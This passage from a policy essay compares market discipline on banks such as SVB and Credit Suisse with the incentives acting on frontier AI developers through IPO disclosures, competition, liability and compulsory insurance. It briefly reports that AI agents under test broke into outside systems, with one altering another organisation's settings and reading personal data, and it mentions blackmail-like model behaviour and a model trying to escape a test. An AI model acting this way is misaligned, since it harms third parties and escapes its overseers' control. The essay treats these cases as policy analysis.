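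The rescue gives large depositors less reason to study their banks. Suppose a company keeps $10 million in a bank with a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next year, and would lose a tenth of the money if the bank failed. Its expected loss is $10,000, which might justify some research or a second bank account. If the company now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the state would protect its deposit, its expected loss falls to $2,000.

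The authorities did not promise to do the same for every bank, and First Republic's customers kept withdrawing money after the announcement. A rescue that depends on whether officials fear contagion may mainly encourage companies to move their deposits to the largest banks, where they would be most confident of being rescued. That would make those banks even more important to the financial system.

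### Credit Suisse

Investors had shown strong disapproval of Credit Suisse for years. In 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and it froze $10 billion of clients' money in funds linked to the failed lender Greensill. Its shares lost most of their value over the next two years. In October 2022 the cost of insuring its debt rose sharply, and clients withdrew a net total of about CHF 110 billion in the last quarter of that year. The bank raised CHF 4 billion of capital and announced a large restructuring, but clients did not regain confidence.

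Credit Suisse's supervisor, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, had also been active. According to its December 2023 report on the crisis, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risk. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. FINMA blamed the bank's management for the collapse but admitted that its own measures had reached their limits. It asked for the power to fine banks and hold named senior managers responsible.

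On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's other large bank, to buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. The state agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's possible losses and guaranteed emergency lending from the central bank, though UBS gave up both guarantees that August. The regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds, a form of contingent convertible debt.

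The AT1 holders therefore lost everything, while shareholders, who normally lose first, received CHF 3 billion. Ordinary bondholders lost nothing. The write-down showed that officials would impose losses on some investors during a panic, though not necessarily in the expected order. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-down unlawful, partly because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements at the time. FINMA said it would appeal. Buyers of such bonds now have to assess how the regulator and the courts might act, as well as the condition of the bank.

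The Swiss government's main reform proposal, from June 2025, would require UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with its own capital. The government estimated that UBS would need about $26 billion more capital, which the bank called excessive. The government also wanted to give FINMA stronger powers, including some that the regulator had requested. The proposals would strengthen rules and supervision, and rely less on investors to restrain the one remaining large bank.

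### Weak supervision, weak rules or too many guarantees?

Slow supervision explains more of what happened at SVB than weak rules do. Guarantees explain little about the period before the run.

If supervision was the main problem, that would explain why so many findings stayed open and why the enforcement agreement never arrived. The Federal Reserve's latest review supports this explanation. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports the review's preliminary finding that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. The review attributes the delay partly to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and to confusion about who could decide.

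Officials disagree about where that caution came from. In interviews for the 2023 review, staff described pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticising them, though no formal policy required this. The new review rejects the explanation that the delays were caused by changes to bank rules in 2018 or by instructions from Randal Quarles, who was then in charge of supervision. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the Inspector General did not blame a culture created by Quarles either. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had already questioned the choice of Starling, the consulting firm that led the new review, because of its links to Quarles.

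According to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), the Fed has not released Starling's full report, and the preliminary findings mostly reassess earlier government reviews. Both accounts may be partly right, since people who already feared making a mistake would probably become even slower if their superiors asked for more proof.

Supervision can improve without expanding. A witness from a bank trade group told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks instead of acting like management consultants. Examiners' long list of technology findings at SVB supports his view, but the bank's unreliable risk models support Tarullo's reply that financial risks often begin with weak processes.

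Supervisory failure does not explain why most analysts recommended buying or holding the shares a week before the run. It also fits Credit Suisse less well, because the supervisor there intervened often and still could not change the bank enough.

Some evidence suggests that the rules were too weak. Under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. It would also have had to report $1.9 billion less capital and face a supervisory stress test earlier than 2024. Any of these might have forced it to act sooner. But even the old rules would not have deducted from its capital the $15.2 billion loss on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* accepts that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. Credit Suisse met its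 capital requirements until the end, which suggests either that the rules measured the wrong things or that no plausible capital ratio can save a bank once its clients stop trusting it.

Guarantees cannot easily explain why SVB's depositors and shareholders paid so little attention to its risks. Almost all its deposits were uninsured, and depositors who were sure of a rescue would not have withdrawn $42 billion in a day. Shareholders had no protection, yet most of the analysts who advised them missed the danger too. Some depositors may have vaguely assumed that the state would help, but a simpler explanation is that they never thought about the bank failing. Some were also less free to leave, because SVB's loan agreements required borrowers to keep deposits there.

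At Credit Suisse, hopes of a rescue may have kept some creditors in place, but clients and shareholders were clearly paying attention. Their reaction weakened the bank without making it safe. Guarantees matter more for the next crisis, because large depositors in the United States have now seen the state protect other large depositors, while holders of AT1 bonds in Switzerland have seen the state impose losses on them.

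## What market pressures act on frontier AI developers today?

Shareholders, customers and employees all give frontier AI developers some reason to be careful, mostly about harms that would make a developer lose money or staff. Lenders and rivals are more likely to push a developer to move faster.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had to publish its accounts and a long list of risks before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic presents itself as an unusually careful developer, so its investors and staff may care more about safety than those of its rivals.

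### Shareholders have a lot to lose but little control

Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its owners therefore have far more to lose than those of the $100 billion firm that refused to spend $2 billion on halving a 1 per cent chance of disaster. If a disaster would wipe out Anthropic's entire value, the same precaution would save its owners an expected $5.5 billion, so they should be glad to spend the $2 billion.

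The company could lose much of that value even if nobody won a lawsuit. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". This risk gives shareholders a reason to want safe models, but it also means that a careless developer bears only part of the loss it causes. Suppose an accident at one of five developers would take $50 billion off the value of each. The careless company's shareholders would lose $50 billion and its rivals' shareholders a combined $200 billion, before counting any harm to the public.

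Fear for its reputation may also lead a developer to focus on the wrong risks. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, Anthropic told investors that blackmail-like behaviour by its models could damage its reputation whether or not it caused actual harm. A developer that wants to avoid bad publicity has more reason to prevent such episodes than to look for dangerous weaknesses that outsiders would not notice.

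Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risk factors, including possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But investors cannot judge from a list of dangers how likely each one is. Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would recognise every capability it should restrict.

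The disclosures also concern investors' losses, because securities law exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A bank's published accounts have the same limitation.

Even shareholders who recognised a danger could do little about it directly. At Anthropic, public shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders or the separate trust that elects a majority of the directors. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders would together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance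 shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct.

This arrangement protects the company from shareholders who want it to take more risk, which matters because bank shareholders have often wanted that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". If he keeps that promise, market discipline will have little effect, whether investors want more caution or less, and the public will be relying on the judgement of the founders and trustees.

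### Lenders and suppliers want growth

Unlike a bank's bondholders, who usually prefer caution, an AI developer's lenders may prefer speed. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Many of these costs are fixed, while customers pay largely for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default under its financing agreements. Lenders therefore have much more reason to worry about a delayed model than about harm to third parties.

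About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months, or roughly $1.3 billion a week on average. If a new model were delayed by six weeks, Anthropic would still owe about $8 billion over that period, although its existing models would keep earning money.

Lenders can put little pressure on Anthropic for now because it has little need for them. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised about $105 billion from the public offering and a private sale of shares. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of the commitments at the next year's rate, leaving aside revenue and other costs. If growth slowed and the money ran down, lenders would gain influence and would probably use it to demand more sales.

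The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which design chips, make them or run data centres. Their technical knowledge could make them better monitors than ordinary shareholders. But several sell to Anthropic or its suppliers, so they gain when it buys more computing, and some also build competing models.

### Customers can leave, but mostly protect themselves

Anthropic relies on a small number of customers and distributors for a large part of its revenue, and has warned that losing even one large customer could hurt it. This gives a large customer bargaining power, which it could use, for example, to ask for stronger safeguards or evidence that the existing ones work before renewing a contract.

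Customers will mostly ask for safeguards that protect them. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to know that the agent won't delete or leak them. The company gains little from a safeguard that stops someone else from using the same model to develop a biological weapon, and may find it a nuisance if it blocks legitimate work.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an industry commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic's business had struggled relative to OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. He attributed this to people disliking several of Anthropic's models, data retention problems with another, and OpenAI's release of an impressive competitor. Data retention is a risk to the customer's own business, and the other two reasons concern quality. This is only one observer's explanation, but it is what one would expect if customers attend closely to their own interests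 and much less to everyone else's.

### Employees see the most

Employees are the best-informed people who can put pressure on a developer, and Anthropic lists a failure to keep key staff among the risks to its business. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, Amodei wrote, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

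Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice partly to show that they would fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. Amodei also has an obvious interest in believing the story. Still, the story describes a market pressure that does not depend on investors understanding the technology.

Staff can also resign and criticise their employer in public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some accused it of pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors. More than 100 people protested against the practice outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company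 over safety, spoke to them.

Eleven days later, Amodei said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security, after moving dozens in the preceding months. The timing is consistent with pressure from staff, but managers might have done the same without it. Many employees also own shares, so they may lose money from a delay that they favour as researchers.

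### What followed the incidents of summer 2026?

In summer 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models at Anthropic gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them changed another organisation's settings and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

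These incidents are a good case for judging market discipline because outside organisations bore the immediate harm. They had not agreed to the tests, so they could not refuse the risk or charge for it. Investors and customers could not watch the tests and learned about them only afterwards.

Both companies then held back some of their work. OpenAI paused some training. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training. It also delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to make the model harder to steal. In November, it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next-generation model.

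Over the same months, most of the reported figures for the two companies' revenue and value rose. The figures for OpenAI are less reliable because Axios and Bloomberg attributed them to unnamed sources.

| Period in 2026 | What the developers held back | Revenue and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| July–September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training. OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra. | Anthropic's quarterly revenue rises 47 per cent to $16.96 billion. Reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion and have it seeking money at a value of about $1.4 trillion. |
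| October | Anthropic discloses a training delay of more than a month. | Reports suggest that Anthropic could be worth up to $2 trillion. |
| November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks. | Anthropic sells shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. |

The pauses do not show that investors or customers forced either company to slow down. Engineers may have needed time to fix what had gone wrong, and managers may have feared new regulation or a worse accident. Amodei said that no incident had triggered the November delay. The delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which even purely self-interested shareholders would want because the model is among the company's most valuable property.

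Rising revenue also does not show that customers were indifferent, because demand for AI was growing quickly and Anthropic might have grown faster without the incidents. Customers who disapproved would have found it hard to switch, since OpenAI had a similar problem. Measuring the effect would require comparing developers that had incidents with similar ones that did not, and there are very few frontier developers to compare.

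The valuations are ambiguous too. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that investors bid the shares up on a day when American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. But the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims, well below the $2 trillion under discussion in October. Some investors may have marked the company down because of safety problems, slower growth or the general fall in share prices.

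Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when trading opened after it announced the November delay. That was a gain of around $90 billion if the company was still worth about as much as at the end of its first day of trading. Investors might have concluded that a delay would prevent an expensive accident. But, as Nolan explains, unconfirmed rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have bought shares because they thought its technology was further ahead than they had realised. Investors also knew about the earlier delay from the October filing. One morning's price change is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that shareholders punish every delay.

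### Does competition weaken restraint?

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Competition can make a willing developer change its mind. Suppose a company expects a delay to save its owners $4 billion by making an accident less likely. If its rivals also delay, it loses $1 billion in postponed sales, so the delay is worthwhile. If they release their models and take its customers, it loses $10 billion, so it releases its own. Every company could face these same incentives, in which case each would prefer that they all wait.

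A change in Anthropic's policy fits this reasoning. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In its October filing, it warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly, and warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A leading company may benefit from a slowdown that keeps its rivals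 behind it, so self-interest, as well as concern for safety, could explain the proposal.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) but would not slow down on its own. The November announcement showed that the second conclusion was too pessimistic, because Anthropic delayed its model without waiting for an agreement with its rivals.

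The details of that announcement still suggest that competition limits what a company will do alone. Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days, less than a quarter of the time he proposed for all developers, though this may be only a first trial.

The opposing view is that competition already rewards safety. Anthropic's founders describe their strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others copy its methods to win customers and recruits. Anthropic advertises its caution to business customers, and its record share offering shows that a reputation for caution need not put investors off, though they may have been attracted by its very capable models and fast-growing sales rather than by that reputation.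 Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay at or near the front of the race, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up as well as to copy its safeguards.

Both effects are probably real, and which one dominates likely depends on the safeguard. Competition should encourage measures that customers can see and that take little time, such as better protection for their data. It is much less likely to encourage a long delay that mainly benefits people who will never buy the product.

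### Is any AI developer too big to fail?

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for the company's computing. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He said that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

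Sacks's argument is stronger for AI developers than for large banks. A developer has no depositors who can all demand their money at once, and many of its customers could switch to another company's model. But they might not be able to switch quickly if they had built their systems around one model or if rivals had no spare computing capacity. They could not switch at all if a fall in demand caused several developers to fail together.

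A collapse would now also hurt many more investors and suppliers. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and the company could soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100, which many savers own through funds. Its suppliers are counting on much of the $895 billion it has promised to spend. Their losses could create political pressure for a rescue, whatever officials said in advance. Bank creditors have seen governments save firms after years of promising not to, so AI investors may reasonably doubt Sacks's promise.

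Researchers could test whether investors expect a rescue by checking whether AI developers' borrowing costs barely rise with their risk, as Acharya, Anginer and Warburton found among the largest American financial companies. An implicit guarantee would encourage lenders to finance more data centres than the business could support. It would probably harm safety less than a guarantee does at a bank, because an AI developer's lenders have little reason to press for safer models even without a guarantee.

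## Could liability and compulsory insurance restrain AI developers?

Liability and compulsory insurance would probably make AI developers more careful about harms that courts can trace and someone can pay for. They would do much less to prevent the largest possible disasters, and fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers that only they can find.

### What firms did when they had more or less to lose

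In the United States after the Civil War, shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. This put a banker's private wealth at risk, and the amount at risk depended partly on when he had married. Under the old law, creditors could generally take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New state laws protected a wife's property from these creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed.

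*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. If two bankers each had $20,000 and a wife with another $20,000, and each faced a claim for $30,000, the one who married before the law changed could lose the full $30,000, while the one who married afterwards could lose only $20,000.

Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, put off admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married after the change were probably younger too, but age does not easily explain why the effect was strongest among those whose liability had fallen most.

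Bankers with more to lose might also have refused loans that were risky but worthwhile. The Cato Institute's *For Richer, for Poorer*, a summary of the same research, describes a test of this using data on about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to adopt steam power, which needed a large upfront investment, in counties with more bank capital. It made no difference whether the bank presidents there had married before or after the law changed.

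In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder, in some parts of the country, to charge a parent company for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in a 2021 paper that where parents gained this protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent compared with subsidiaries elsewhere. Emissions seem to have risen because the plants spent less on controlling pollution, rather than because they produced more.

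Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas comes closest to testing compulsory insurance. In the early 2000s the state began requiring oil and gas producers to buy bonds to help pay for abandoned wells and other environmental damage. About 6 per cent of producers left the industry immediately, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the smaller producers that stayed, output fell by around 5 per cent and environmental performance improved sharply. The largest producers, which could have paid for their damage anyway, kept producing as much as before.

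Together these studies are good evidence that firms take more care when their owners or managers cannot avoid paying for the harm their firms cause. But the harms studied were familiar, and the sums were small enough for somebody to pay. An insurer in Texas could look up what it cost to plug a well, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes.

### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

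Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor accident could do more damage than the owner could pay for. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers had no history of meltdowns from which to calculate a premium. The Act and its later amendments divide the cost of an accident into layers:

- The owner's private insurance pays first. In 2024 this cover was $500 million for each site.
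- If the insurance runs out, every licensed reactor in the country pays an equal share of the remaining cost, up to about $158 million each in 2024. With about 95 reactors, this layer could supply roughly $15 billion.
- Above that, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the victims.

An accident that did $10 billion of damage would use up the $500 million of insurance and leave the owner of each reactor owing $100 million. The owner of the damaged reactor would lose it, but would pay the same $100 million towards victims' claims as the owner of any other reactor. The charge therefore adds little to an owner's reasons for running its own reactor safely, though it does give owners a reason to care how their competitors run theirs.

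After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor owners founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. The shared charge may have encouraged them to do so, but it had existed since 1975, and the owners also feared stricter regulation. No accident has triggered the charge, and government inspectors have watched the plants throughout, so the nuclear record cannot show what liability and insurance would achieve alone.

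Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that limiting what owners must pay does not limit the damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He would hold AI developers liable without a cap.

### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

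In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. For a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, courts apply strict liability, and the defendant has to pay no matter how careful it was. Weil wants courts to treat the development of powerful, poorly understood AI systems the same way.

Weil doubts that negligence law would reach the most important decision, whether to release a model at all. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the journey was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow about AI, asking, for example, whether the developer ran the usual tests. But safety methods are immature, so a model that has passed every usual test could still be too dangerous to release. A developer that had to pay for any harm its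 model caused would have a reason to delay the release.

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, replies in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law is better suited to AI than its critics think. Courts can find that a company was negligent to release a product at all. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

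Weil also worries that a victim could prove a developer was careless and still lose. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim would have to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody fully understands the model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. They have done so for people who were not warned about a dangerous product, because it is hard to prove that someone would have heeded a warning.

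Strict liability may also block useful products, because a developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. For example, a model might earn its developer $2 billion, save other people $10 billion by helping them secure their computers, and cause $5 billion of expected harm through misuse. Society would gain $7 billion from its release, but under strict liability the developer would lose $3 billion. Weil argues that developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm if AI's benefits exceed its risks, but this is less convincing when many of the people who benefit are not customers.

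Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, such a developer loses everything after a disaster, whatever precautions it took, whereas under negligence, good precautions might persuade a jury to excuse it. In his example, a developer with $5 billion of assets can choose among three safety regimes to reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster. The table shows the total cost of each regime, assuming that victims always sue and, in the last column, that courts excuse any developer with at least the advanced regime.

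| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected total cost to society | Cost to developer, strict liability | Cost to developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

The developer would choose the basic regime under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can do better. But on these figures, negligence would not give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, although he thinks it would. That regime costs $200 million, twice what the developer could expect to lose if it took no precautions. If courts excused only developers with the comprehensive regime, this developer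 would choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

For the largest disasters, the choice between the two rules therefore matters less than how much a developer can lose. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue against a single rule for AI because different uses and harms call for different rules. That seems sensible for ordinary injuries. Negligence has the advantage of covering accidents during internal testing and the theft of a model, which the special law on defective products may not cover because the developer has sold nothing.

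### Damages for a near miss

Weil accepts that no court could make a developer pay for the worst catastrophes, so he proposes punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system caused a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay these damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. His example is a system that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial. Its deceit would be evidence that a more capable system might do something far more harmful.

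The damages for each near miss should equal the harm from a catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in harm and 1,000 near misses are expected for each one, the developer responsible for a near miss would owe $10 billion, which a large company could pay. If only ten are expected, the developer would owe $1 trillion. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with medicines.

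Courts would also have to estimate from little evidence how likely a catastrophe had been. Some warnings would not lead to a lawsuit. If a model tries to escape from a test and fails, there is no victim who could sue, and the developer may be the only one who knows. The prospect of enormous damages would then give the developer a reason to keep quiet, or to avoid tests that might reveal such behaviour.

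### Would disclosure duties stop developers from looking away?

Ramakrishnan is most troubled that liability can penalise developers for investigating dangers. An investigation creates documents that victims' lawyers can use to show that the developer knew about the risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. Strict liability would not remove the problem, since evidence that a model can cause harm would still help victims win. It could even make secrecy more attractive. Victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that the attacker used a particular model if anyone can download it, whereas there may be a record if customers can reach it only through the developer's servers.

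Investigating risks matters more in AI than in most industries because developers hold so much of the expertise, and outsiders do not yet understand some of the gravest risks. Developers have their own reasons to look for dangers, such as protecting their customers and reputation, so liability only needs to add enough incentive to make them investigate.

Suppose a test costs a developer $20 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a danger. If it does, the records would add an expected $500 million to the developer's legal costs, so the test adds $50 million on average. The test would also save the developer an average of $30 million by revealing dangers in time to fix them. The developer would therefore be $40 million better off, on average, not running the test.

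van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggested that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or state that doing so counts as evidence of care. A duty only to disclose known dangers could make matters worse by giving developers another reason not to know. A duty to investigate is more promising, and so is protection for what a developer finds. If the records of this test could never increase its legal costs, running it would leave the developer $10 million better off. But that protection would also cover a company that found a danger and ignored it. Protecting only those that reported the danger promptly and responded well would avoid this, but somebody would have to judge the response.

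In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan considers stronger measures. A developer that had not looked for the harm, or had not employed independent investigators, would pay extra damages after losing a lawsuit. After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers could be personally liable. The New England evidence gives some support to personal liability, because those bankers behaved differently when more of their household's wealth was at stake. Managers' personal wealth would cover almost none of the losses from a catastrophe, but they would still have a strong incentive to avoid losing it.

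Extra damages would work less well because the developer pays them only if harm occurs and a victim wins. If the chance of that were 5 per cent, the penalty for skipping the test would have to exceed $800 million to outweigh the $40 million saving. A large developer could pay that after an ordinary accident, but not after a disaster that had already bankrupted it. An inspector with an even chance of noticing the missing test could achieve the same with a fine of just over $80 million, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

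Disclosure duties could therefore correct much of the problem for known risks and standard tests, if somebody checks that developers comply. They are much weaker for unfamiliar risks, because a legislature cannot require tests for dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer could run every required test and still avoid the question most likely to produce bad news, much as bank examiners sometimes complete their checklists and miss the danger.

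Ramakrishnan concludes that developers need oversight before harm occurs, from officials or independent private bodies with legal powers, and that liability should support that oversight. In 2024 he argued in a newspaper article that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous claim might race ahead with a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive, like an insolvent bank that gambles with its depositors' money.

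### What a compulsory insurer could do

Insurers might supply some of this oversight. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, which he thinks makes it a better judge than an auditor the developer pays. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to decide which models were safe.

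Insurers would cover the whole company for one year at a time. They would reassess the developer after a major change, such as starting to train a new frontier model, releasing a model for anyone to download, or finding that a model could do more than the insurer had evaluated. Insurers would charge more when a system was hard to assess, giving developers a financial reason to be open. Refusing to run a test would therefore raise the premium, which could offset some of developers' fear of creating evidence.

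Insurance also creates moral hazard, and Trout offers a way to judge when an insurer's oversight will outweigh it. He first asks what already distorts a firm's decisions, such as an inability to pay damages, a race with competitors or overconfident founders. These distortions leave room for an insurer to improve those decisions, but whether it does depends on how well it can observe and influence the firm. That varies with the kind of risk, customer, insurer and market.

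The same insurer can affect two developers very differently. Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, saving an average of $100 million. A developer rich enough to pay for the accident would buy the precaution without insurance. One with only $1 billion of assets would not, because the precaution would save it an average of just $10 million.

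If both developers were fully insured, their decisions would depend on the discount for taking the precaution. An insurer that could verify half the improvement might offer $50 million, and both developers would take the precaution. If the insurer could verify less and offered only $30 million, neither would. Insurance would then have made the richer developer more dangerous without making the poorer one safer.

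Trout sees little reason to expect safety benefits from insuring small risks, or accidents that mainly hurt a firm's own customers, because market pressure already gives firms some incentive to prevent them. He expects more from insurance against catastrophic accidents that harm other people. Critics of using insurers as regulators have found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or helped customers avoid liability by completing checklists or hiding information.

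Weil relies on competition between insurers to produce accurate prices. Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual that the developers own jointly. His proposed law would cover only catastrophic risks and forbid a developer to meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owned alone. A single insurer could build expertise and would have no rival to undercut it, but developers that owned it might prefer low premiums to strict inspections. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he reports that it did not fund the research.

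Weil does not expect premiums to reflect the most extreme losses, because an insurer can go bankrupt too. If a developer carries $10 billion of cover, the insurer pays $10 billion whether an accident causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. A 1 per cent chance of either accident adds about $100 million to the premium, though the expected harm from the larger one is $10 billion.

Much more cover would be difficult to find. The $100 billion firm discussed earlier would need another $300 billion of accurately priced insurance before its $2 billion precaution paid for itself. By comparison, the US programme for terrorism insurance limits total payments to $100 billion a year, even though the government shares the cost.

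Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He adds that precautions against smaller losses often reduce the chance of a catastrophe too. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which would also matter in a much worse accident. This argument is good for security and containment but weaker for preventing the use of a model to build a biological weapon, because that risk might not produce any smaller insurance claims first.

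### Making rivals share the bill

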